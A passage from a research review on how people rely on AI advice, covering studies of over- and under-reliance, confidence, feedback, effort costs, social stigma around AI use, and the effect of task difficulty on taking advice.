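However, only 2 of the 150 people who saw plain recommendations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. Everyone else would have done at least as well by copying every recommendation. A second experiment with 600 people compared four displays of uncertainty. The type of display made no significant difference to accuracy, and 34 people beat the AI. Marusich and colleagues suggest that few people beat the AI because they had exactly the same information as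 it did. The experiments show that showing laypeople the AI's uncertainty helps them a little when the AI is more accurate than they are, but not how much it helps when the two are equally accurate.

The uncertainty estimates are also less well validated than the paper suggests. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the AI's predicted probabilities for them. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between these probabilities and the true answer. Scores below about 0.25 identified the cases that the AI had got right. But on a two-option task, a score below 0.25 roughly means that the AI gave the right answer a probability of more than half, so this result follows almost by definition. It doesn't show that predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

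### Judging reliance against a rational benchmark

To judge how well someone used advice, a researcher needs to know how well they could have used it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two reference points. The rational baseline is the accuracy of always following the AI or always following one's own judgment, whichever is higher. The rational benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer more likely to be right. The difference between the two is the most accuracy anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

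Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from switching on the wrong cases. For the person who feels sure on 70% of cases and works with the first AI, the baseline is 85.1% and the benchmark is 92%, assuming that feeling sure or unsure is the only clue available. Reaching the benchmark requires switching in about half of all disagreements. If the person never switches, the whole 7-point shortfall is reliance loss. If they switch in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements, they have the ideal switch rate but still score about 85%, and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss.

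Guo and colleagues applied this method to the LSAT data of Bansal and colleagues and found that workers relied on the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only a little. Nearly all of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from accepting recommendations on the wrong questions. The main calculation assumes that the ideal decision maker knows a generous amount about how each question turned out, though a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. The result also depends on an estimate of what the workers would have answered alone.

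### The cost of reading advice

In theory, advice that takes no time or effort to read cannot hurt an ideal decision maker, who can always disregard it. Amin and colleagues use this point to define an AI's value to a particular person as the improvement it makes possible beyond what that person already knows. If reading the advice does take time or effort, the improvement has to be large enough to justify it.

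For the person with the first AI, advice on an unsure case raises the chance of a correct answer by 23 points, from 62% to 85%. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct review, so this gain is worth 1.15 cents. A worker who is right 85% of the time and takes 17 seconds per review earns about a quarter of a cent per second before bonuses. Consulting the AI on an unsure review is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about four and a half seconds. On a sure review it isn't worth any time, because the person would keep their own answer whatever the AI recommended. If a mistake cost $1,000, the same 23-point gain would be worth $230, and consulting the AI on an unsure case would clearly be worthwhile.

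Saving effort can also be a reason to follow the AI. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, copying every recommendation without reading the reviews is as accurate as ignoring every recommendation, and it takes much less time. Equal accuracy alone therefore justifies either policy. Ignoring the AI makes more sense when the person will form an opinion anyway or can easily spot the AI's mistakes, while copying makes more sense when working out an answer is slow, as on the LSAT.

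### When the AI is clearly better

Now suppose that the AI is right on 97% of cases and the person on 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. Only the AI is right on 0.97 × 0.15 = 14.55% of cases, and only the person is right on 0.85 × 0.03 = 2.55%. The AI is therefore right in about 85% of disagreements, and the person would be 12 percentage points more accurate by always following it. This conclusion depends little on how much their mistakes overlap. The AI would be right in 83% of disagreements if the two never made the same mistake, and in all of them if the person shared every one of the AI's mistakes.

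Feeling sure is no longer a good enough reason to overrule the AI. In cases where the person is 95% accurate, an AI that is 97% accurate is still right in 63% of disagreements. To have good reason to overrule it, the person would need to be more than 97% likely to be right on a particular case, or to know something that the AI does not. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, in many studies where advice improved people's decisions, the AI was more accurate than they were, so people could have improved just by always following it.

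In another clinical example from Campagner and colleagues, people did worse than the AI advising them because they often ignored it when it was right. Medical professionals judged short endoscopy videos for the risk of bleeding, with advice from a simulated AI. Alone, they were right on 73% of decisions, while the AI was right on 83%. With the advice, they were right on 78%. They kept their own answer in 70% of disagreements, and the AI was right in 61% of those. Campagner and colleagues describe such cases as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but here people seem to have overruled the AI too often. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 649 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 75 times.

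Smaller differences in accuracy are hard to notice. If the AI is 90% accurate and the person 85%, again with unrelated mistakes, the AI is right in about 61% of disagreements. Telling this apart from an even split fairly reliably takes about 150 disagreements, which means nearly 700 cases with feedback. Someone who has seen only 50 cases can reasonably treat the two as equally accurate, and this mistake lowers their accuracy by at most 5 points.

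### How often are people and AI still equally accurate?

People and AI are less often equally accurate now that models have improved, as GPT-5's near-perfect LSAT results suggest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On decision tasks, AI alone did significantly better than people alone, while on creative tasks the two were closer. People working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models are older than the best now available, so the current gap on decision tasks is probably wider.

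An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together did better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate.

Researchers can still find tasks on which people and a 2026 model perform about equally, but they have to look for them. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty sets of test questions and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. Many of the others were too easy for the models. On the 3,957 remaining questions, which included judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying, Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% and groups of three laypeople, voting together, on 62.5%.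 The match is therefore partly due to how the questions were selected, and it may not hold for individuals.

Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78% accuracy. Both were wrong on the other 22%, well above the 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Shi and colleagues then tried to get closer to 78% with automatic rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by confidence. Across 260 setups, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

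Advice can also reduce the potential gain by making people's mistakes more like the AI's. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale.

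## How does a person decide whether to take the advice?

People offered a recommendation usually form some view of their own, decide whether to look at the AI's answer, and then decide how far to move towards it. If they learn whether they were right, they may treat the next recommendation differently. Confidence in their own answer influences them throughout, but it is often a poor guide to whether they are right. The effort of checking advice and the fear of seeming dependent on AI can also discourage people from using it.

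### Forming an opinion

People can be very sure of wrong answers even on simple tasks. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 659 people to each identify one handwritten digit, and another 665 to each label one online review as good, average or bad. Everyone saw an AI's answer next to the item, and most also saw an explanation. The researchers chose items that people had often got wrong in a pilot study, and selected them so that the AI was right on half.

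Participants then said whether they were very confident in their decision. On reviews, 87% were very confident about easy items and 86% about hard ones, and 74% of the confident answers to hard reviews were wrong. People were somewhat better at recognising when a digit was hard, with 85% very confident about easy digits and 66% about hard ones. Of the confident answers to hard digits, 43% were wrong.

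On the reviews, people's confidence was therefore almost useless for judging when they needed advice. A scenario analysis in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that if designers could control people's self-confidence perfectly, performance would rise by 47.6% through less under-reliance and by 51.6% through less over-reliance. Nobody has such control, so these figures are upper limits.

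Cau and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI more often on easy reviews than on hard ones, but that difficulty made no significant difference on digits. They had expected more agreement on hard items, where people had more reason to defer to the AI. The experiment recorded only agreement, so the result doesn't show that uncertain people relied on the AI less. Suppose the AI is right half the time and people ignore it. If they are always right on easy reviews, they will agree with it 50% of the time. If they are right on half of the hard reviews, and otherwise pick one of the two wrong labels at random, they will agree with it only 37.5% of the time.

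Participants' accounts suggest that they relied mostly on their own reading. For both easy and hard items, they ranked the digit or review itself as more helpful than the AI's answer or the explanation.

### Deciding whether to consult the advice

Outside experiments, people often have to ask for advice before they see any. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could request a plan from ChatGPT, and the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. People were more likely to request advice when they had little confidence in their own planning and a lot of confidence in the AI's.

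People who took the advice became more confident in the AI, while those who declined it became more confident in themselves, even though they had seen nothing to compare their plan with. They may therefore be less inclined to ask next time.

In a second study of 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would receive advice. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Some of that confidence was misplaced. The researchers had deleted a key step from each of ChatGPT's plans, and people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step.

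### Deciding whether to move, and how far

After seeing the advice, a person can keep their original answer or change it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, divide this decision into two stages. In the first, activation, the person decides whether to use the advice at all. In the second, integration, they decide how much to change their answer.

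The researchers tested this activation-integration model on four tasks that require no special training, with about 100 to 150 American crowd workers on each. Workers answered 32 two-option questions by placing a slider between "definitely" one answer and "definitely" the other. They then saw advice on the same scale and could move the slider. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier workers, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from a person. They told everyone it was 80% accurate. An answer counted as activated if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its width.

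| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy of the advice | Adviser people thought better | Activated, "human" advice | Activated, "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 65.7% | 76.6% | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | 72.5% | 80.5% | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm in online posts | 73.1% | 78.9% | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income above $50,000 | 70.5% | 73.4% | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

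On every task, people more often used advice from the kind of adviser they thought was better at that task. But when they did change an answer, the adviser's label made no significant difference to how much they changed it. This is the main evidence that people decide whether to use advice and how much to change their answer in two separate stages. It isn't conclusive, because the label changed how often people used the advice by only about 6 percentage points, and an equally small effect on the size of the changes could have gone undetected.

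Several things affected whether people used the advice:

- **Their own confidence.** An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of a change by about 44%.
- **The advice's confidence.** The same increase in how confident the advice was raised the odds by about 24%.
- **Agreement.** When the advice favoured the answer that the person had already chosen, the odds of a change were about 79% lower.
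- **Beliefs about the adviser.** An increase of one standard deviation in the belief that this kind of adviser was the better one raised the odds by about 28%.

The slider's design accounts for part of the effect of agreement, since someone already at the end of the scale cannot become surer. Activation is also a looser measure than the switch rate, because it includes people who only go from, say, 60% to 70% sure of the same answer.

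The effect of people's own confidence was more robust than the effect of the advice's confidence. It appeared again among about 200 people in the United Kingdom and 200 in Asia, and in a small experiment with 37 dermatologists. The advice's confidence no longer had a significant effect when the researchers described the advice as 95% accurate.

### Giving too much weight to one's own opinion

Psychologists have long found that people underweight advice from other people compared with their own first opinion. A large recent experiment found that people also underweight advice from AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. They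 then saw an AI assistant's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a confidence score, and could revise their estimate.

People left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. Thirty-two people never changed an estimate in 160 rounds, and another 302 changed some but fewer than half. People's first view already matched the recommendation in 62.5% of cases, so many of the unchanged estimates are unsurprising. But even if people kept their estimate every time they agreed with the AI, they also kept it in at least 43% of the cases where they disagreed.

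The AI was right on 76.3% of the faces. If estimates above 50% count as "over 21", people were right on 61.8% before the advice and 66.2% after it. They gained 4.4 percentage points, but would have gained 14.5 by adopting every recommendation.

How much people changed their estimate depended on what it was at first. When the AI confirmed a belief that was already nearly certain, people hardly changed their estimate. The table shows the average change when the AI contradicted them. The last column gives the estimate that the AI's record would justify if the person's first estimate was well calibrated and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

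| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average final estimate | Justified estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | About 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | About 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

By this standard, people moved much too little when they were unsure, which is when the advice could have helped them most. They moved too far when they were nearly certain, although that may have been sensible if their certainty was often misplaced. On average, these large moves still left people on the same side of 50%, so a yes-or-no measure would miss most of them.

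The large moves seem to conflict with the finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that confident people are less likely to use advice. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because someone at 2.5% can move much further than someone at 45%, so a few complete reversals can outweigh many unchanged answers. When Kovach and colleagues compared people instead of individual answers, more confident people did rely less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave the AI an average weight of 0.34. People who rated their confidence in their own first estimates ten points higher out of 100 gave the AI about 0.03 less weight, and people who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher gave it about 0.03 more.

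Information about the AI's accuracy made little difference. Half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and that it did better than most humans. Their final accuracy was no higher than that of the other half, and both groups later estimated the AI's accuracy at 67% to 68%.

### Learning from feedback

People who see results can adjust quickly, but participants in the face experiment never found out whether they were right, and neither their accuracy nor their use of the advice changed much over the 160 rounds.

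In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 people play an online game about drilling for oil. Players clicked on 25 squares of a map and saw after each click how much oil they had found, minus an environmental cost on some squares. The game required no expertise, and players could learn where to drill because nearby squares had similar yields. Most players had an AI that suggested a square before each click. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy by adding random error to its suggestions.

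Following the AI blindly would have been a poor strategy. Players without help earned a median of 80, 66 and 61 points per click on the easy, medium and hard maps, while even the most accurate version of the AI would have earned 69, 65 and 60 by itself. Players with an AI scored 88, 71 and 62, so they benefited from its advice even though the AI alone would have scored lower than players without help.

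The researchers measured reliance by the distance between the suggested square and the one the player chose. With the least accurate AI, players gave the first suggestion some weight. After that, they drilled about as far from the suggestions as two random squares would be from each other. They drilled closer to the suggestions of the more accurate versions. Some of this closeness is probably agreement rather than influence, because a good suggestion points to a rich area that a competent player might choose anyway.

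Players' opinions of the AI followed its accuracy much less closely than their use of it did. In a survey after the game, most rated the AI's acceptability between 20 and 30 out of 40, and the median ratings for the best and worst versions differed by less than 5 points. Many players who had in effect stopped using the worst AI still rated it as moderately acceptable.

Feedback can also mislead people when they react to only a few cases. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and more sharply than they would in a human adviser. The order in which people see mistakes can also matter. Cau and colleagues describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw an AI's weaknesses first later relied too much on themselves, while those who saw its strengths first relied too much on the AI.

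Early mistakes are weak evidence about an AI's overall accuracy. An AI that is right 84% of the time, as Marvin was on the book reviews, will make at least two mistakes in its first five recommendations about 18% of the time, so the worker who gave up on Marvin after two incorrect answers may have been unlucky.

Without feedback, people have to guess when the AI is wrong, and these guesses seem to have little lasting effect on how they use its advice. Kovach and colleagues examined cases where a recommendation contradicted a person's strong belief and the person barely changed their mind, which suggests they thought the AI was mistaken. People then seemed to rely less on the next recommendation, but the effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other factors.

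### The effort of checking

Looking at advice takes time even when people don't follow it. Players in the oil game took about 55 seconds per map with the AI and 37 seconds without it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh effort against what they stand to gain when choosing whether to do a task alone, check the AI's answer, or copy it. If checking is as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check and tend to either ignore the AI or copy its answer. They are more likely to check when the task is hard and the AI makes its answer easy to verify.

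The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. In some conditions the AI also showed its path through the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. People got feedback during practice but not in the main part of the studies.

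When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted wrong answers less often in easy mazes than in medium ones. This is weak evidence about effort, because the researchers kept only the easy mazes that all six of their test workers had solved, and people who find the exit themselves have no reason to accept a wrong answer.

A better test keeps the maze the same and changes the explanation or the pay. Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but had no clear effect in easy or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace, did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty. Colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall made mistakes obvious, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

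In a study with 114 people, over-reliance on the AI was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), on a statistical scale that does not convert directly into percentage points.

These studies measured how often people accepted wrong answers but not how often they rejected right ones. They show that effort and reward affect whether people check advice, but they only indirectly support the idea that people ignore good advice because checking it takes too much effort.

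### The fear of looking dependent on AI

People may also reject advice because of what others will think. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online job marketplace. Each sorted 50 blurred photographs of things such as bears, boats and clocks into 16 categories. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and could then switch. Almog told them that the AI was 85% accurate. Their first answers were right only about 55% of the time, so they had good reason to follow its advice.

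The job paid $10, and workers could be rehired at twice the rate based on a personnel specialist's assessment. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only how accurate they were, and for the rest, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the AI's help.

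| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, disagreements only | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible did not become more selective. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but these were no more accurate. When Almog reversed a random 14% of the switches in the other group's results, that group's gain from the AI's advice fell almost exactly to the first group's level, so the workers whose switching was visible seem to have passed up good and bad advice alike.

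To find out what workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose one strength to highlight in public feedback on their profile. Of those who expected the feedback to mention their use of AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose feedback would not mention it. Almog had reminded the first group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may have influenced their choice. But in a later questionnaire, workers rated this confidence as the most important quality to show in work with AI and the least important in work generally.

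The fear was hard to remove. Workers who learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork used the AI no more than the others whose switching was visible. The fear was also realistic. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another and paid them more if the person they were paired with did well, but they still marked people down for using AI. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's rating by about one point, and each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36 points.

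## Do people use AI advice less when the task is simpler?

In most experiments that varied task difficulty, people gave AI advice less weight on the easier version. The differences are modest, and the study that made the idea well known is now in doubt. Most of the experiments also changed how often participants were right on their own, so they are better evidence about difficulty than about complexity.

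### The classic study and its replication

The usual reference is *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007) by Francesca Gino and Don Moore. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs and could revise an estimate after seeing another participant's. Gino and Moore reported that people relied too little on advice for easy tasks and too much for difficult ones, whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to ask for it.

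Later papers on advice have cited this as an established finding, but Moore is no longer sure of it. He explained why in November 2024 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. The site launched in 2023, after other researchers alleged that several of Gino's papers contained fabricated data. Gino denies the allegations.

Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analyzed the data for both 2007 studies. He has never had the raw data, and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results. He says a replication failed to confirm those results, and that he is "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims".

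Moore does not allege that these data are false, but a result that its co-author cannot reproduce and that failed to replicate is weak support for a general claim about advice. The advice in these studies also came from other people, so even a solid result would have been only indirect evidence about AI.

### When difficulty should matter

Gino and Moore argued that task difficulty should not have affected how much weight their participants gave to advice, because the adviser was another participant doing the same task. A photograph that is hard for one person is usually just as hard for the other.

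Suppose that the person's errors and the adviser's are unrelated, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If s is the typical size of the person's error and a is the typical size of the adviser's, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is:

best weight on advice = s² ÷ (s² + a²)

The table applies this to estimates of someone's weight.

| Task and adviser | Person's typical error | Adviser's typical error | Best weight on advice |
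|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, another participant | 5 kg | 5 kg | 0.5 |
| Hard, another participant | 15 kg | 15 kg | 0.5 |
| Hard, an AI that copes well | 15 kg | 5 kg | 0.9 |
| Hard, an AI that copes badly | 15 kg | 30 kg | 0.2 |

When the adviser is another participant, averaging the two estimates works best on both tasks and reduces the typical error by about 29%. With an AI adviser, relying on the advice more for harder tasks makes sense only if the person's errors grow faster than the AI's as difficulty increases.

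### How rarely researchers vary complexity

Few experiments have deliberately varied complexity or difficulty. Salimzadeh and colleagues surveyed articles published between 2019 and 2022 and found little evidence that researchers had considered complexity when designing their experiments. Some had chosen a task because plenty of data existed for it, and others because earlier studies had used it. Raees and Papangelis noted in 2026 that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance.

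One exception in the survey is an experiment by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues with two levels of complexity. Participants did equally well at both, which Salimzadeh and colleagues attribute to learning during the experiment. The equal scores are weak evidence about reliance, because people could have relied on the AI more in the complex version and still scored the same.

### Counting people in photographs

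In the largest independent test, published in 2021, researchers at the University of Georgia ran three preregistered experiments. About 1,500 crowd workers estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs, then saw advice and could revise their estimates. Five photographs were hard, with up to 5,000 people. The other five were easier, enlarged quarters of hard photographs, with as few as 15 people.

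The researchers told workers that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was actually always the correct number.

In the first experiment, with 530 workers, the weight of advice was about 0.15 higher on hard photographs than on easy ones. Someone whose first guess was 1,000 people below the advice would therefore move about 150 people further towards it on a hard photograph than on an easy one.

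Most of this effect was not specific to AI. Workers relied on advice more when the photographs were hard, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from a crowd. The increase was only about 0.04 larger for the algorithm, and that difference was almost the same in all three experiments.

Earlier studies had found different results. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that task difficulty did not affect how much people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's, and Andrés Abeliuk and colleagues found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. The Georgia experiments controlled difficulty more tightly than either study because each easy photograph was part of a hard one.

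To calculate the weight of advice, the researchers had to drop every case in which the worker's first guess equalled the advice, as it would for anyone who had counted the 15 people correctly. In the first two experiments, this left only cases in which the worker had made a mistake and the advice would have corrected it. So when workers gave the advice less weight on easy photographs, they were missing chances to improve their answers, though some may not have bothered to correct a count that was off by one or two.

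The researchers also excluded anyone who gave the advice the same weight every time, including people who ignored all of it. Only 14 workers in the first experiment did this, so including them would have changed the averages little. But because the results cover only people who used the advice at least occasionally, they cannot show whether an easy task makes someone disregard an AI completely.

### Searching for relevant posts

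*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) made a task harder by making it more tedious. Its 392 participants searched a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city, and tagged the posts that mentioned illness. About 36% of the posts mentioned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard one. For most participants, an AI suggested ten posts once they had tagged three, and updated its suggestions after each further tag.

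People acted on the AI's suggestions 50% of the time in the easy version of the task and 57% in the hard one (p = 0.039), even though the AI was less accurate in the hard version. Difficulty accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in use.

This was probably reasonable, because a useful suggestion saved much more work in the hard version. Someone opening posts at random would have to read about 11 to find a relevant one, compared with about three in the easy version. Participants could also search by keyword, which would have narrowed the gap. Without AI, the median participant tagged 70 posts in the easy version and 50 in the hard one.

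Each post was about equally easy to judge in both versions, since anyone can tell whether a message mentions a fever. That may be why people rarely followed bad suggestions. Of the suggestions they accepted, about 1.5% were irrelevant in the easy version and 3% in the hard one. Ha and colleagues interpret the increase as greater over-reliance. But the AI also offered more irrelevant suggestions in the hard version, so participants could have been just as careful and still accepted more of them.

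Participants who did the hard version used the AI more than those who did the easy one, but reported slightly less trust in it. Within each version, people who trusted the AI more tended to use it more, but the correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.25).

### Planning trips

Reliance and trust also diverged in an experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*. They asked 258 people to plan trips with an AI's advice, and varied both the amount of information and how unpredictable the outcome was. People relied on the AI more when the task was complex and uncertain, but less appropriately. They seem to have accepted more advice without getting better at telling which advice to accept. Their trust in the AI stayed about the same.

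A second trip-planning experiment appears at first to contradict this. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 256 people work in pairs to find the most efficient of ten routes on each of three trips. The simple version had four constraints to consider, such as travel time and fare. The complex version had eight, including weather and traffic. The researchers also varied uncertainty by giving some pairs exact values and others only ranges or probabilities.

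Each person in a pair first chose a route alone. The two then compared their choices in a chat, saw the AI's recommendation and agreed on a final answer. The AI was right on two of the three trips.

According to the paper's abstract, pairs disagreed with the AI more when complexity was high. In the results, however, agreement differed by only 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.06). Agreement differed much more between low and high uncertainty. The first three rows of the table show the published averages.

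| | Low complexity | High complexity | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals right before advice | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs right after advice | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Agreement with the AI | 56% | 51% | 65% | 43% |
| Agreement expected if the AI had no influence | 52% | 38% | 58% | 32% |

People who find fewer of the right routes will agree less often with a mostly accurate AI even if they ignore its advice, so the last row adjusts for this. It is an estimate based on people's accuracy before they saw the advice. It assumes that their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that they chose among the nine wrong routes at random.

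Pairs' agreement with the AI was about 4 points above this estimate on simple trips and about 13 points above it on complex ones. The AI may well have influenced them more when the task was complex, even though they agreed with it less. The estimate is crude, partly because the partners also influenced each other and no pairs worked without an AI. Both gaps are smaller if the estimate uses the pairs' final accuracy instead, but the gap for complex trips is still larger.

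Accuracy also improved more on complex trips, by 7 points compared with 3 on simple ones. Some of that gain may have come from talking to a partner. The two versions also did not differ much in complexity. The complex trips had eight pieces of information, which is medium complexity on the scale Salimzadeh and colleagues used in their survey, so the experiment does not show what happens when a task has dozens.

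### Simple tasks and generative AI

Researchers have written less about how task difficulty affects people's use of language models and other generative AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether seeing an AI make errors on easy tasks puts people off using it. Participants saw an AI attempt tasks ranging from easy to hard, then stated how much they would pay to use it. Those who followed little news or other content about AI bid more after seeing it make five errors on hard tasks than after seeing it make five on easy ones. Participants who followed a moderate amount or a lot of it showed no such difference.

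A mistake on an easy task is easier to notice, and it may also seem like a stronger reason to doubt the AI's other answers. But language models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, so one easy mistake may be a poor guide to how the AI will do on a harder task.

People don't necessarily stop consulting an AI when a task is simple. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies with easy and difficult versions of 12 kinds of task. For one kind, the easy version was to name one Olympic medalist and the difficult version was to name five. People underestimated the rate of AI use and overestimated how much it helps on simple tasks.

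Such misplaced expectations could lead people to ask an AI for help with something they could do as quickly alone. They could still give its recommendations little weight when they have formed their own opinion.

### More work and less confidence

One possible reason people rely more on AI for hard tasks is that advice saves them more work. This would apply even if they could easily judge whether the advice was right, as they could in the search for posts about illness. It would also mean that people doing simple tasks disregard advice mainly because they don't need the help.

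However, more information does not always make people work harder. In the experiment with pairs, people choosing a route by themselves took an average of 389 seconds with four constraints and 376 seconds with eight. They explored the map about as much in both versions. They may have ignored some of the extra information, which would help explain why their accuracy fell by 21 points.

A second possibility is that people become less sure of their own answers. The crowd-counting experiments support this. On a four-point scale, workers' confidence was more than half a point lower on hard photographs. When the researchers controlled for workers' initial confidence and accuracy, and for other factors, the extra weight workers gave to advice on hard photographs fell from 0.13 to 0.08. Confidence therefore probably explains part of the effect, and perhaps more than these figures suggest, because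 a four-point scale is coarse.

Confidence can have this effect only if people notice that a task is hard. The people who labelled online reviews in a study by Cau and colleagues mostly did not notice. This could be one reason the effect of difficulty varies so much between experiments.

### Missing the AI's mistakes

People may also find it harder to recognise wrong advice when the task is hard. If this were the only effect of difficulty, they would accept more wrong recommendations but no more correct ones. It can't be the full explanation, because in the first two crowd-counting experiments all the advice was correct and people still gave it more weight on hard photographs.

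People seem to use advice less on simpler tasks partly because they can tell when it is wrong. In the third crowd-counting experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Workers gave this inaccurate advice about 0.11 less weight than accurate advice, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. Taken at face value, the estimated interaction (−0.146) means that the gap disappeared on hard photographs. A worker can tell that a photograph of 15 people doesn't contain 30, but has little way of telling 5,000 from 10,000.

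Salimzadeh and colleagues describe two older experiments that also varied how much information people had. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants struggled to detect an AI's errors when shown more features of each case, apparently because of information overload. Bansal and colleagues had earlier found that people and an AI together performed worse as the number of visible features rose.

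In the doctoral thesis *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, Estévez Almenzar (2025) studied non-experts doing two tasks in which mistakes can do serious harm. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, or predicted from a list of 23 items whether a prisoner would commit another violent crime. They worked on easy or hard sets of cases, with systems of varying accuracy. Accurate systems could improve their decisions, but inaccurate systems had a disproportionate influence when the cases were hard.

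The extra reliance on hard tasks can help or harm, depending on how good the AI is. In a computer simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), the rate of over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest when the AI was poor, but only to 0.16 on the hardest when the AI was good. The simulated people behave as the model's designers assumed, so these figures show what could happen and are not estimates of what people actually do.

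On hard tasks, people cannot easily check an AI's answer against their own, so they need another way to judge how good the AI is. Estévez Almenzar found that briefly showing people how a system performed before they started work helped them match their trust to its accuracy and made them less likely to over-rely on a poor system.

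## Does experience change how people use information about a system's uncertainty?

People who cannot check an AI's answer may still be able to judge when to doubt it if the system shows how uncertain it is. They have to interpret this information correctly and know how to act on it, and experience could help with both. Few studies have compared experienced and inexperienced people, and most of those are small. These studies suggest that novices respond to uncertainty information and can benefit from it, but often misread it. People with years of practice in the field can misread it too.

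### Experienced operators in an air defence scenario

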